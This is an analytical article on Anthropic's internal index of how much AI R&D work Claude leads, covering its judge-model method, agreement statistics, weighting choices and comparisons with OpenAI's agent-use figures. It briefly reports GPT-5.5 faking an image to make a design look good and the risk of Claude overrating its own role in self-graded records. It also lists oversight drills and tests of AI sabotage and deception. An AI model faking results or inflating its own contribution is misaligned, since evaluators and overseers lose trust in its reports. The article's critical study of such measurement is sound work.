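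Suppose the category is "diagnosing changes in test scores". The agent goes through a month of records and finds eleven such jobs. In seven, an engineer asked Claude to find the cause and did nothing more until approving the answer. In three, the engineer stepped in to rule out a wrong explanation, and in one the engineer did everything by hand. The agent writes this up and attaches the messages that support it. The judge compares the write-up with the definitions and has to pick one level for the whole category. AL4 seems likely, but the three interventions are some reason to choose AL3.

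Splitting the job helps because an agent that both collects the evidence and picks the level might settle on a level early and then look for messages that support it. A judge that only reads write-ups can also apply one standard across all categories, which would be hard for dozens of busy engineers. But the judge depends on what the agent gives it, so it will overrate Claude's part when human contributions left no record.

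The February figure, under 1%, is based on a list that Anthropic drew up from July data, so it applies July's categories to work from five months earlier. Employees can describe last month's work fairly well, but few could say how closely they directed Claude on a given kind of task half a year ago, so the February rating depends even more on written records. If staff and their tools kept fewer records of AI use in February, the judge would have found less evidence of Claude leading, and the rise to 26% would look steeper than it was. Using the same judge for both months would at least prevent a change of judge from producing a false trend.

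### The check against staff

Anthropic's main evidence that the ratings are sound is a comparison with its own staff. Employees rated their own areas of work on the same scale without seeing the evidence that the model had gathered. Anthropic reported three results:

- The model and an employee chose exactly the same level 59% of the time.
- Two employees chose the same level as each other 35% of the time.
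- The model's rating and the human one were no more than one level apart 97% of the time.

Keeping the evidence from employees mattered because people who work with an AI agent tend to adopt its view. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For choices with more than one reasonable answer, the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If Anthropic's employees had read the agent's write-up before choosing a level, high agreement might have shown only that the write-up was persuasive.

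The 35% is low, but two colleagues can disagree for ordinary reasons. One may work on a team that hands whole jobs to Claude while the other's team doesn't, in which case each describes the same category accurately for their own team. They may also interpret "leads" differently, since Anthropic regards that boundary as subjective.

Employees' ratings match the judge's 59% of the time and each other's 35% of the time, but this may only mean that the judge is more consistent than the staff, not that it understands the work better. A judge that applies one standard throughout brings fewer quirks to a comparison than a second employee would. If each employee matched the judge 59% of the time, independently of the others, two employees would both match it about 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 0.35). They would also agree with each other whenever they differed from the judge in the same way, so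 the observed 35% is, if anything, a little lower than this simple picture predicts. The judge could also be consistent without being right, for example if it always rated the work one level too generously.

Staff opinion is also an uncertain standard for checking the judge. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, one of a series assessing the dangers of its own models, to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion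 about risk, partly because of evidence that had appeared since. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reported that the survey covered 16 people and had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented the results.

Choosing a level for one's own area is easier than answering most questions in a survey about catastrophic risk, but people can still misjudge how much of the work Claude does. The 59% is therefore a rate of agreement, not a measure of the judge's accuracy.

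The precision of the 59% also depends on the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 14 percentage points either way. With 500, it would be about four points, or somewhat more if a few employees supplied many of the ratings.

### How often two raters would agree by luck

Two raters who choose levels at random will sometimes agree, and they will agree more often if both favour one level. For example, two such raters might assign levels in roughly the proportions Anthropic reported for August: 9% AL2, 65% AL3 and 26% AL4. The August results imply the AL3 and AL4 figures only roughly, and putting all the rest at AL2 is an assumption. The chance that both raters pick a given level is that level's share squared.

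| Both raters pick | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AL2 | 0.09 × 0.09 | 0.8% |
| AL3 | 0.65 × 0.65 | 42.3% |
| AL4 | 0.26 × 0.26 | 6.8% |
| The same level, in total | | 49.8% |

These two would match about half the time. They would be more than one level apart only if one picked AL2 and the other AL4, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.09 × 0.26, or 4.7%. They would therefore be within one level of each other about 95% of the time without reading any evidence, so 97% is a much weaker result than it sounds.

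A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount of agreement beyond chance that the raters could have reached:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.59 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) ≈ 0.18

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. By a common rule of thumb, values up to 0.2 count as "slight" agreement. A judge that ignored the evidence and rated everything AL3 would agree 65% of the time with an employee whose ratings followed the assumed mix, more than the 59% above, and would never be off by more than one level.

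This probably underrates the real judge, because the employees almost certainly didn't use that mix. If they had, two of them would have matched about 50% of the time by luck, but they matched only 35% of the time. They must have spread their ratings over more levels or favoured different levels from one another, and either would reduce the agreement that luck can explain.

The effect can be large. For example, the judge's mix might stay as before while employees put 10% of their ratings at AL1, 25% at AL2, 35% at AL3, 25% at AL4 and 5% at AL5. These proportions are invented only to show how much depends on them.

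| | Employees use the judge's mix | Employees spread out more |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and employee match by luck | 50% | 32% |
| Judge and employee within one level by luck | 95% | 78% |
| Two employees match by luck | 50% | 26% |
| Kappa for the reported 59% | 0.18 | 0.40 |

On the second assumption, the judge agrees with staff well beyond chance, and the 97% is impressive. The three published percentages fit both assumptions, so an outsider would need the full table of paired ratings to choose between them. The table would show how many items received each combination of ratings, such as AL3 from the judge and AL4 from the employee, and anyone could calculate the real kappa from it. A low kappa would still need careful interpretation, because when most of the work really is at one level, raters have little room to do better than chance.

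### Which way the disagreements run

For the headline figure, the direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. Suppose the judge and the employees rate the same 100 items, the judge puts 26 at AL4, and the employees agree with it on 59. If the employees move ten of the judge's AL4 items down to AL3 and ten of its AL3 items up to AL4, and the other 21 disagreements are about lower levels, their ratings also give a share led of 26%. If they instead move 16 items down from AL4 and none up, and the other 25 disagreements are about lower levels, their ratings give 10%.

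Agreement is 59% in both versions. Random disagreement tends to cancel out when Anthropic adds up hundreds of categories, although it can still distort the total if there are many more items on one side of the line than on the other. A consistent bias toward higher or lower ratings doesn't cancel out. A reader of the index would learn more from seeing what share of the same items employees and the judge each put at AL4 than from any of the three agreement figures.

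### Claude grading Claude

The procedure has Claude assess its own contribution, which it could overrate even without favoring itself. Agents write much of the record of their own work, and an agent might write "identified the cause and fixed it" when an engineer had supplied the crucial hint in a short message. The investigating agent has to notice that message, and the judge has to give it enough weight. Using separate copies of Claude guards against one copy defending its own earlier conclusion, but if Claude tends to overlook such hints, the other copies are likely to overlook them too.

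Anthropic's answer is to compare Claude's ratings with those of staff, who don't share Claude's habits and know what they contributed. This is the right kind of test, but how reassuring it is depends on the missing table, and a single round won't stay valid indefinitely. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how an AI judge can go out of date. The Center tests AI systems on jobs that clients might pay for, such as floor plans and 3D models, and it built an AI judge to decide whether a client would accept the result. It tuned the judge so that its acceptance rate for four earlier systems matched the human one, 3.3%. The judge then badly overestimated the two newest models, which weren't included in the tuning. The newer work had visibly improved, but its appearance could also be misleading. For example, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake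 one good-looking picture of its design.

That judge assessed the quality of finished work, while Anthropic's assesses who did what, so the failure may not carry over. Still, Claude's reports will presumably become fuller and more polished with each version, so a judge that agreed with staff one month could give Claude too much credit a few months later. This would raise the index just as a real increase in automation would. Repeating the staff comparison at every update would catch the error.

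There is also good evidence for AI checkers in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), which measured how many errors language models could find in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99% of the errors in a set of papers that contained one error each. An AI judge from August 2026 could therefore be very good at reading many records closely. But Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott could score their checkers against known errors, and there is no such set of correct answers for whether Claude "led" a repair.

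Some of what goes into a level can be measured without interpretation. In a study of Claude Code use, Anthropic had a model label the kind of work in each session from its transcript, then checked the labels against data recorded automatically. Over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes, though that figure doesn't count sessions that changed code but got another label. Anthropic could check the index's ratings in a similar way. Software can count how many messages an engineer sent between the first request and the final approval, how often the engineer interrupted the agent, and how much of the agent's code the engineer rewrote. No such count defines AL4, but if engineers in an "AL4" category interrupted as often as those in an "AL3" one, something would be wrong with the ratings.

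### A company with an interest in the answer

A high figure supports Amodei's case for pacing and advertises Claude, and it could also appeal to investors. In early November, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was planning to go public later that month in what could be the largest share offering ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

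Anthropic also has reasons to prefer a low figure. A lab that says it is close to automating its own research invites regulation, and Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On that question, METR was more inclined than Anthropic to think that automation had gone far. The mix of ratings in the index, with a good deal at AL4 and nothing at AL5, suits both the interest in a high figure and the interest in a low one, because it describes a very useful model that people still supervise. It could equally be an accurate description of the company in August.

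Nothing in the published figures suggests that anyone adjusted them, but a company with a stake in the result can still influence it through many small decisions about which instructions to give the judge and which definition of "leads" to use. Anthropic has responded to this concern mainly by being open about its procedure. According to Wheatley, it described its methods in enough detail for other labs to use them. The Korean guide *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* reports that it also held a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements. A workshop can find flaws in the method, but someone outside Anthropic would have to examine the records to find out whether the 26% is right.

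### What outside checking would take

According to the same guide, verifying the index requires a method that all labs share and a check of the judge model by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic also plans to have embedded evaluators, who would have access to the underlying evidence.

To share a method, labs would have to agree on how to sample the work, what counts as one category, which records the investigating agent may read, and where AL3 ends and AL4 begins. They had made only a start on this by December 2026. OpenAI had also used Epoch AI's taxonomy, but two labs can use the same list of tasks and still rate them by different standards. On 4 December, Kaplan wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing AI development, which suggests that much of the collaboration was still to come. His post was about a different measure, pretraining loss, which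 falls as a model gets better at predicting text. He published Anthropic's curve in response to one that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had released the month before. If labs test their models on the same text, loss is easier to compare than automation levels because no judge has to interpret a definition.

The easiest of these checks would be to give the same write-ups to a model from another company, such as OpenAI or Google, and see whether it chose the same levels. If it put 15% of the work at AL4 where Claude had put 26%, the headline figure would depend heavily on the choice of judge. The second model should also do some of the investigating, since a new judge can't correct for evidence that Claude's agent never collected. A random sample of the categories would be enough. The Korean guide suggests checking Anthropic's compute figures in a similar way, by rerunning the classifier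 on a random subsample. The main obstacle is secrecy, because the records describe how Anthropic builds its models and the company won't want to send them to a competitor's servers. It could avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines. No outside rating of this kind appears to have been published by early December.

The embedded evaluators, who had begun work by November, are also meant to verify Anthropic's safety practices and report incidents. The terms for outsiders working there have already changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August Risk Report for METR, using only the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

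For its separate assessment of research speed, METR had data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether they mattered to the findings. Chan and Huamani report that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies do give it access to their models. METR was better placed to check the index than an outsider had been a few months earlier, but it used its access to study how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not to rate the work in each category again.

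Evaluators with that much access could test the 26% directly. They could draw a few dozen categories at random, taking more from either side of the line between AL3 and AL4, and interview the people who did the work. They could assign their own levels before looking at Claude's, then publish both sets side by side, even if Anthropic had to black out the category names.

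## What the 26 percent figure adds up

The judge model leaves Anthropic with several hundred separate ratings, which the company has to combine into one percentage. Each category counts as led if it is at AL4 or AL5. It also needs a weight, a number that fixes how much it contributes to the total:

share led = total weight of the categories at AL4 or AL5 / total weight of all categories

The choice of weights can change the result even if every rating is right. IT之家 gives the number of tasks and categories but not the weights. If all 378 narrow categories count equally, Claude led about 98 of them in August and at most three in February. If each category counts in proportion to its number of tasks in July, the categories that Claude led in August contain about 3,900 of the 15,000 tasks. Those categories could be a few dozen large ones or a couple of hundred small ones.

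Anthropic states its weights in other research. Its *What work can robots do?* (2026) weights tasks by working time. It finds that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, and that these tasks take up 34% of all working hours. In a report from its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic weighted the tasks in each occupation by Claude's success rate and by their importance to the job. This made some occupations look more exposed to AI and others less. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how AI researchers divide their time, which would supply time weights for AI R&D.

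### The same ratings under four sets of weights

A small invented lab with four kinds of work shows how much the weights matter. One manager scores how important each kind of work is, in their own opinion, out of 100.

| Work | Level | Equal weights | Tasks | Staff hours | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing data pipelines | AL4 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Diagnosing changes in test scores | AL3 | 1 | 30 | 90 | 20 |
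| Designing experiments | AL3 | 1 | 15 | 210 | 30 |
| Choosing research directions | AL2 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| **Share led (AL4 or higher)** | | **25%** | **50%** | **12.5%** | **10%** |
| **Share at AL3 or higher** | | **75%** | **95%** | **87.5%** | **60%** |

Pipeline repairs are short and frequent, so they make up half the tasks but take only an eighth of the staff's time. If a lab counted tasks, it would report a share of work led by AI five times as high as if it used the manager's scores.

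Weighting by staff hours makes a category count for less the more human time Claude saves in it. Suppose each repair took an engineer three hours before Claude led the work and takes one hour now. At the old hours, repairs would make up 150 of 500 hours, and the share of work Claude leads would be 30% instead of 12.5%.

A lab could instead use the hours that people would need without AI, but that can give some work too much weight. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Counting those four years would give the fixes a very large weight, even though Anthropic says this kind of work wouldn't have happened without Claude.

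### The published figures

According to the August figures, 26% of the work was at AL4, between 64% and 74% was at AL3, and less than 10% was at AL0, AL1 and AL2 combined. IT之家 doesn't give separate figures for those three lowest levels, so its numbers don't show whether people still do any of the work entirely without AI.

IT之家 also gives no breakdown by kind of work, though the 164 broader headings in Anthropic's list would make one possible. Anthropic's June essay suggests what it might show. In engineering, people still supplied the goal but no longer had to supply the method. In research, Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It was still much weaker at choosing goals in both. The work at AL4 in August therefore probably included many repairs and routine experiments, but little choosing of research directions.

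The monthly series is just as sparse. For the months before August, IT之家 and Reuters give only their two starting figures, for February and March. If both are right, nearly all of the rise to 26% took place in the five months after March, at an average of five percentage points a month. Without the months in between, many different curves fit:

| Curve from 1% in March to 26% in August | When it reaches about 50% | What happens next |
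|---|---|---|
| Straight line, adding five points a month | January 2027 | Reaches 76% in June 2027 |
| Steady percentage growth, nearly doubling each month | September 2026 | Passes 100% in November 2026, which is impossible |
| S-curve, fastest at the halfway point and then levelling off | October 2026 | Reaches about 90% in January 2027 |

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has extrapolated Anthropic's internal data anyway. He concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The straight line in the table roughly agrees with the first date. The second date needs a further assumption, because people could still be supervising every task even if Claude led all the work.

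### Crossing the line

The share led rises only when a category moves from below AL4 to AL4 or above. This can make a modest change in the work look dramatic. Suppose a lab has 100 equally weighted categories, with these invented ratings:

| | AL2 | AL3 | AL4 | Share led | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 24 | 75 | 1 | 1% | 2.77 |
| August | 9 | 65 | 26 | 26% | 3.17 |

From the first row to the second, the share led rises 26-fold, while the average level rises by 0.40, or about 14%. Fifteen categories move from AL2 to AL3, 25 move from AL3 to AL4, and the other 60 don't change. The share led rises so sharply because many categories started at AL3, one level below the cutoff.

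The change inside a category can also be small. Suppose the judge gives AL4 whenever an engineer steps in no more than once per job. A category where engineers stepped in twice per job in February and once in August would add to the share led, while one where they went from ten times to twice would add nothing, even though Claude's role there changed far more.

Whether this happened at Anthropic depends on the levels its work had reached in February, and IT之家 gives only the share led for that month. If the invented lab had started with 1 category at AL4, 20 at AL3, 49 at AL2 and 30 at AL1, its share led would still have gone from 1% to 26%, but its average would have risen from 1.92 to 3.17, about three times the rise in the table. For August, the reported figures put Anthropic's average between about 2.96 and 3.26, however the work was split among the lower levels.

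Because the levels are only ranks, the average also depends on how they are scored. Someone who thinks the later steps matter more could score AL2, AL3 and AL4 as 2, 4 and 8. With the same ratings, the average in the table would then rise by 37%, from 3.56 to 4.86, instead of by 14%. Epoch AI's definitions give no reason to prefer one scoring over the other. Publishing the percentage of work at each level for every month would avoid the choice and let readers see whether work was bunched below AL4.

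Anthropic's robot study shows how much a figure can depend on where the threshold is set. Robots can do tasks that fill 34% of working hours, but they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. In the R&D index, the threshold also affects how the share of work led by Claude changes over time. So much of the work was just below the threshold in August that the share could rise a lot in a short time. The rise would slow once most of that work had crossed, even if Claude kept improving at the same rate, and a category moving from AL4 to AL5 wouldn't change the share at all.

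### A shopping basket of research work

Anthropic froze its list of categories for much the same reason that statistical offices measure consumer prices using a fixed list of goods, such as bread, petrol and rent. If an office looked only at total household spending, it couldn't tell whether prices had risen or households had bought more. In Anthropic's index, the categories correspond to the goods and the automation levels to their prices.

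A measure without a fixed list of categories is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in a June essay that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff decided which problems to give Claude during that time, and Anthropic warns that changes in their workload can make the rate fluctuate. If engineers come to trust Claude with harder problems, the rate could fall even as the model improves. The index avoids this problem by rating the same categories each time.

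A clean comparison also requires fixed weights. If the small lab in the first example counted tasks and had 100 pipeline repairs one month instead of 50, its share led would rise from 50% to 67%. This would look like progress in automation even though no ratings had changed.

Fixed baskets go out of date. A price index that still used a basket from 2000 would contain no smartphones and would give too much weight to things people no longer buy. Epoch AI noted that new tasks could similarly complicate tracking the automation of AI R&D over time.

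Anthropic's July list is too recent a basket for February. It leaves out anything that people did in February but had given up by July, perhaps because Claude had made it unnecessary, and it can include work that hardly existed in February. Economists call an index a Laspeyres index if it uses the basket from the start of a period, and a Paasche index if it uses the one from the end. The July list is close to a Paasche basket for the rise from February to August, and it will work like a Laspeyres basket for later months.

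### When AI changes the work itself

The makeup of the list matters because of an objection to this kind of measure. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote about earlier Anthropic estimates that "fraction of work done by AIs" is relatively useless because it ignores "the fact that having AIs changes *what work* a company does".

Suppose a team did 100 tasks in February, all led by people. In August, people still lead those 100 tasks, and Claude leads 300 clean-up jobs that nobody had time for before. Counting by tasks, Claude's share in August is 75% if the team uses a list drawn up that month, but 0% if it uses its February list, because Claude has taken over none of the work people were doing then.

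Anthropic's 800 fixes in April resemble those clean-up jobs, as do the exploratory tools that staff now build with Claude. Because Anthropic drew up its list three months after the fixes, the list may contain a good deal of work that exists only because Claude made it easy. Freezing the list stops new work of this sort from raising the share led after July. It does much less to protect the comparison with February, so some of the 25-point rise could come from additional work. The comparison would be more convincing if Anthropic also published a figure covering only the categories people were already working on in February.

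Anthropic dealt with the problem more directly in a March poll of 130 research staff, which asked how much more they produced with Claude on only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The Redwood commenter preferred to compare AI's help with having a faster or larger staff, but thought even this comparison was imperfect because writing code by hand would still take a lot of effort. A faster staff without AI would write less code than the present staff does with it, and would spend the time on other things. What a lab chooses to do depends on how much effort each task takes, so there is no fixed quantity of work to divide between people and machines.

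People's work also changes. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) relates Anthropic's experience to cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of safety science in the early 1980s, when computers were taking over control of safety-critical systems. The field's central idea is that automation gives people different work, some of it new, rather than just reducing it. Hochstein notes that agents at Anthropic spend more time waiting for human input than working, so human attention has become the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers were putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, and that junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring than before.

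The frozen list doesn't reflect these shifts, so the share of listed work that Claude leads could approach 100% while people remained fully occupied with work that Claude doesn't lead.

Statistical offices periodically replace ageing baskets and link the new ones to the old series. Anthropic could do the same by sampling its staff again in January 2027 and rating both lists for that month. If the share led were 60% on the July list and 40% on the January list, the 20-point gap would measure how far the company had moved towards work that people still lead.

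## How the index differs from measures of AI use

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published many figures about AI's part in their research. Most of them measure how much staff use AI, how much they produce with it, or how much they think it helps, rather than the share of work that AI leads. An engineer could run ten agents all day, merge five times as much code as before and report in a survey that she gets twice as much done, but Claude would lead none of her work if she still directed every step.

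### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

The fullest figures on use are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, eleven days before the index. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. Before June, the agents ran for less time in total than the humans worked.

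Agents can run in parallel, and the count includes sub-agents that other agents start. If a researcher's agent starts three sub-agents and all four run for two hours, they add eight hours, or one full agent-workday. The measure counts running time regardless of results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem, although the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) called it "more than three days of research output" for each human day.

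OpenAI also reported that by mid-August, its median researcher used more than $600 a day of inference (running a trained model), valued at the API prices that outside developers pay. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. At the start of the year, the median researcher had made only modest use of agents. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

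Because use is this uneven, few researchers may be close to the average of 3.1. For example, if nine out of ten researchers ran one agent-workday each and the other ran 22, the average would be 3.1.

OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so some of the increase might have happened without better agents.

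### What the agents do there

OpenAI used Epoch AI's taxonomy to sort its coding agents' tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. In January, most of the activity was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the agents' output.

Token counts are a poor guide to who does the planning. A research direction might fit on one page, while carrying it out could take millions of tokens, so planning would account for a small share of tokens even if AI did all of it. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The token breakdown also leaves out human work, so it can't show how much of each kind of work people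 do.

At OpenAI, agents seem to have replaced some of the technical help that colleagues used to give, which a rise in tokens alone couldn't show. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

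OpenAI's figures on human intervention come closest to what an automation level measures. The company had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the most recent six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Those hours refer to human working time, although Kahn describes them as the time the agents took.

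A single intervention doesn't determine the automation level, because AL4 allows some course correction. The "1 or more" interventions category includes both jobs in which a researcher redirects an agent once in a day and jobs in which the researcher steps in every ten minutes. The figure also excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include some of the most open-ended research, and it can't cover work that researchers never gave to an agent.

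### Code as a measure of output

Anthropic has published more about output. In its June essay, it reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It gave newer figures in the prospectus for its share offering, which it filed in October and amended on 2 November. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

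The May figure for Claude's share, over 80%, covers lines merged into production code, and the September figure may not count the same thing. Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code, so part of the rise to September could come from a broader definition. The jump from eightfold to more than 45-fold in one quarter is much larger, and a change in what Anthropic counted might explain some of that too.

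According to the autumn figures, engineers produce 45 times as much code as in 2024, and Claude writes 90% of it. If Anthropic measured both figures in the same units, the other 10% is 4.5 times the whole 2024 amount. Engineers are unlikely to type more code by hand now than they did before Claude wrote most of it. For the remainder to equal the 2024 amount, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. The June essay suggests an explanation: Anthropic's system fails to identify some of Claude's code, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include code that other software generates automatically.

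Even an exact count of lines would be a weak measure of what engineers accomplish. Two programs can do the same job in 200 lines or 2,000, and the shorter one is often easier to maintain. In research, the most valuable result of a month's work might be a change to one training setting. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The company says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad the count, but AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. For that reason, a post from Redwood Research includes a guess that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

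A reader discussing an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, described another reason for caution. Suppose an engineer spends half her week coding and half on other work, such as planning and meetings, and every new feature needs both in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, she could spend the whole week on the other work, but she would finish only twice as many features and produce only twice as much code. On these assumptions, an eightfold rise is possible only if engineers now produce far more code for each hour of other work, perhaps by testing more ideas in code. Another comment in the same discussion describes testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before.

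More code also needs more checking, and Anthropic reported in June that human code review had become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before anyone merges them. In the company's test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code, but that the company didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

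### What staff say about the benefit

Surveys can cover benefits that a count of lines of code doesn't measure, such as a better analysis or a dead end abandoned quickly. In Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

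Anthropic found the overall claim plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. It noted that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact wording of the question. It also noted that METR had found developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The comparison is hard to imagine for anyone who has relied on AI for a long time. One employee in the June essay hadn't written any code for about five months. People might also mean different things by "four times", since working four times as fast is not the same as having three extra colleagues.

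Some of METR's criticism of the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report also applies to the March poll, especially that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. METR had recommended more respondents and finer-grained answer choices. The March poll of 1,300 people was about eight times as large as the earlier survey, but if most respondents overestimate the benefit, a larger sample won't correct the error.

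Chan and colleagues propose staff surveys as one of their metrics, but point out that the answers can be biased in either direction. People may exaggerate the benefit of a new tool, then understate it once they get used to it and expect more. They may also leave out gains on tasks they no longer consider part of their job. For example, a researcher might forget to count the gain from debugging if Claude took over all of hers last year.

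Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* stresses the need for credible measurements of how much AI raises productivity inside labs. The author thinks this would be hard but doable. One way would be to randomly assign comparable tasks to people with and without AI and compare the results. This would avoid relying on opinion, though the tasks would have to resemble a lab's real work.

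### How the measures move apart

Each of these figures can change without a corresponding change in the share led. The hypothetical lab below changes one thing at a time about how its engineers work and keeps everything else the same.

| Change | Agent hours | Amount of code | Benefit staff report | Share led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers start four agents on each job and keep the best result | Four times as many | Same | Slightly higher | Same |
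| A faster model finishes the same jobs in half the time | Half as many | Same | Higher | Same |
| Claude writes long sets of tests under close direction | More | Much more | Slightly higher | Same |
| Engineers let Claude find the cause of failures instead of choosing it themselves | Same | Same | Higher | Higher |

Only the last change affects who makes the decisions, and only that change raises the share of work led by AI. It would not show up in counts of agent hours or code.

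Anthropic's own figures diverged in much the same way. Reuters puts the share of work Claude led in March at 1%, but the median respondent to the staff poll that month reported about four times the output. These figures are consistent if much of the work was already at AL3. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of the code, although it had led only 26% of the work in August. At AL3, Claude may write nearly all the code for a task, so its share of the code could approach 100% before it led any work.

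The share of work Claude leads can also rise while its share of the code stays the same. If Claude takes charge of summarising test results or drafting research memos, it leads more of the work without adding much code. Once Claude writes 95% of the code, that figure has little room to rise, even if engineers start handing it whole projects.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic can't be ranked

OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which means that agents account for about 76% of the combined hours. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because it measures running time, while Anthropic's measures the kind of role AI plays. Agents at OpenAI could run for 76% of the hours under close human direction without leading any of the work.

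The closest match to OpenAI's figure of 3.1 comes from Wilmers and colleagues, who found that interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every employee hour in August. That is almost twice as high, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is ahead. OpenAI's figure covers its research organisation and includes sub-agents, while Anthropic's is limited to interactive agents and appears to cover employees across the company. OpenAI also says its data cover most but not all use of coding agents, because the tools change so quickly. Even with identical definitions, a lab with slower agents would report more hours for the same work.

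Both labs used Epoch AI's research, but OpenAI took the list of tasks and Anthropic took the levels, so the shared source doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI hasn't published a share of work at AL4, and its finding on interventions can't be used as one. If agents completed 45% of a group of tasks without help, that figure would cover only successful tasks that researchers chose to give them, whereas the index also includes work that people keep for themselves.

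One company could lead on AI use while another leads on the index. For example, a lab with plenty of computing power might run huge numbers of agents on closely supervised experiments, while another runs fewer but lets them handle whole jobs.

### Metrics that the index doesn't cover

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March because they thought no single metric could track AI R&D automation and its effects. The first five in the table below come from experiments, the next two from surveys, and the following three from records of daily work. The last four describe how a lab organises its staff, money and rules.

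| Metric | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| 1. AI R&D tests | How well AI performs research and engineering tasks |
| 2. Team comparisons | How people alone, AI alone and mixed teams perform on such tasks |
| 3. Oversight drills | How often a lab's safeguards catch an AI that testers have told to sabotage research |
| 4. Misalignment tests | AI's tendency and ability to deceive, sabotage or cheat |
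| 5. Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in computing power needed to reach a given test score |
| 6. Staff views | How researchers use AI and how much they think it helps |
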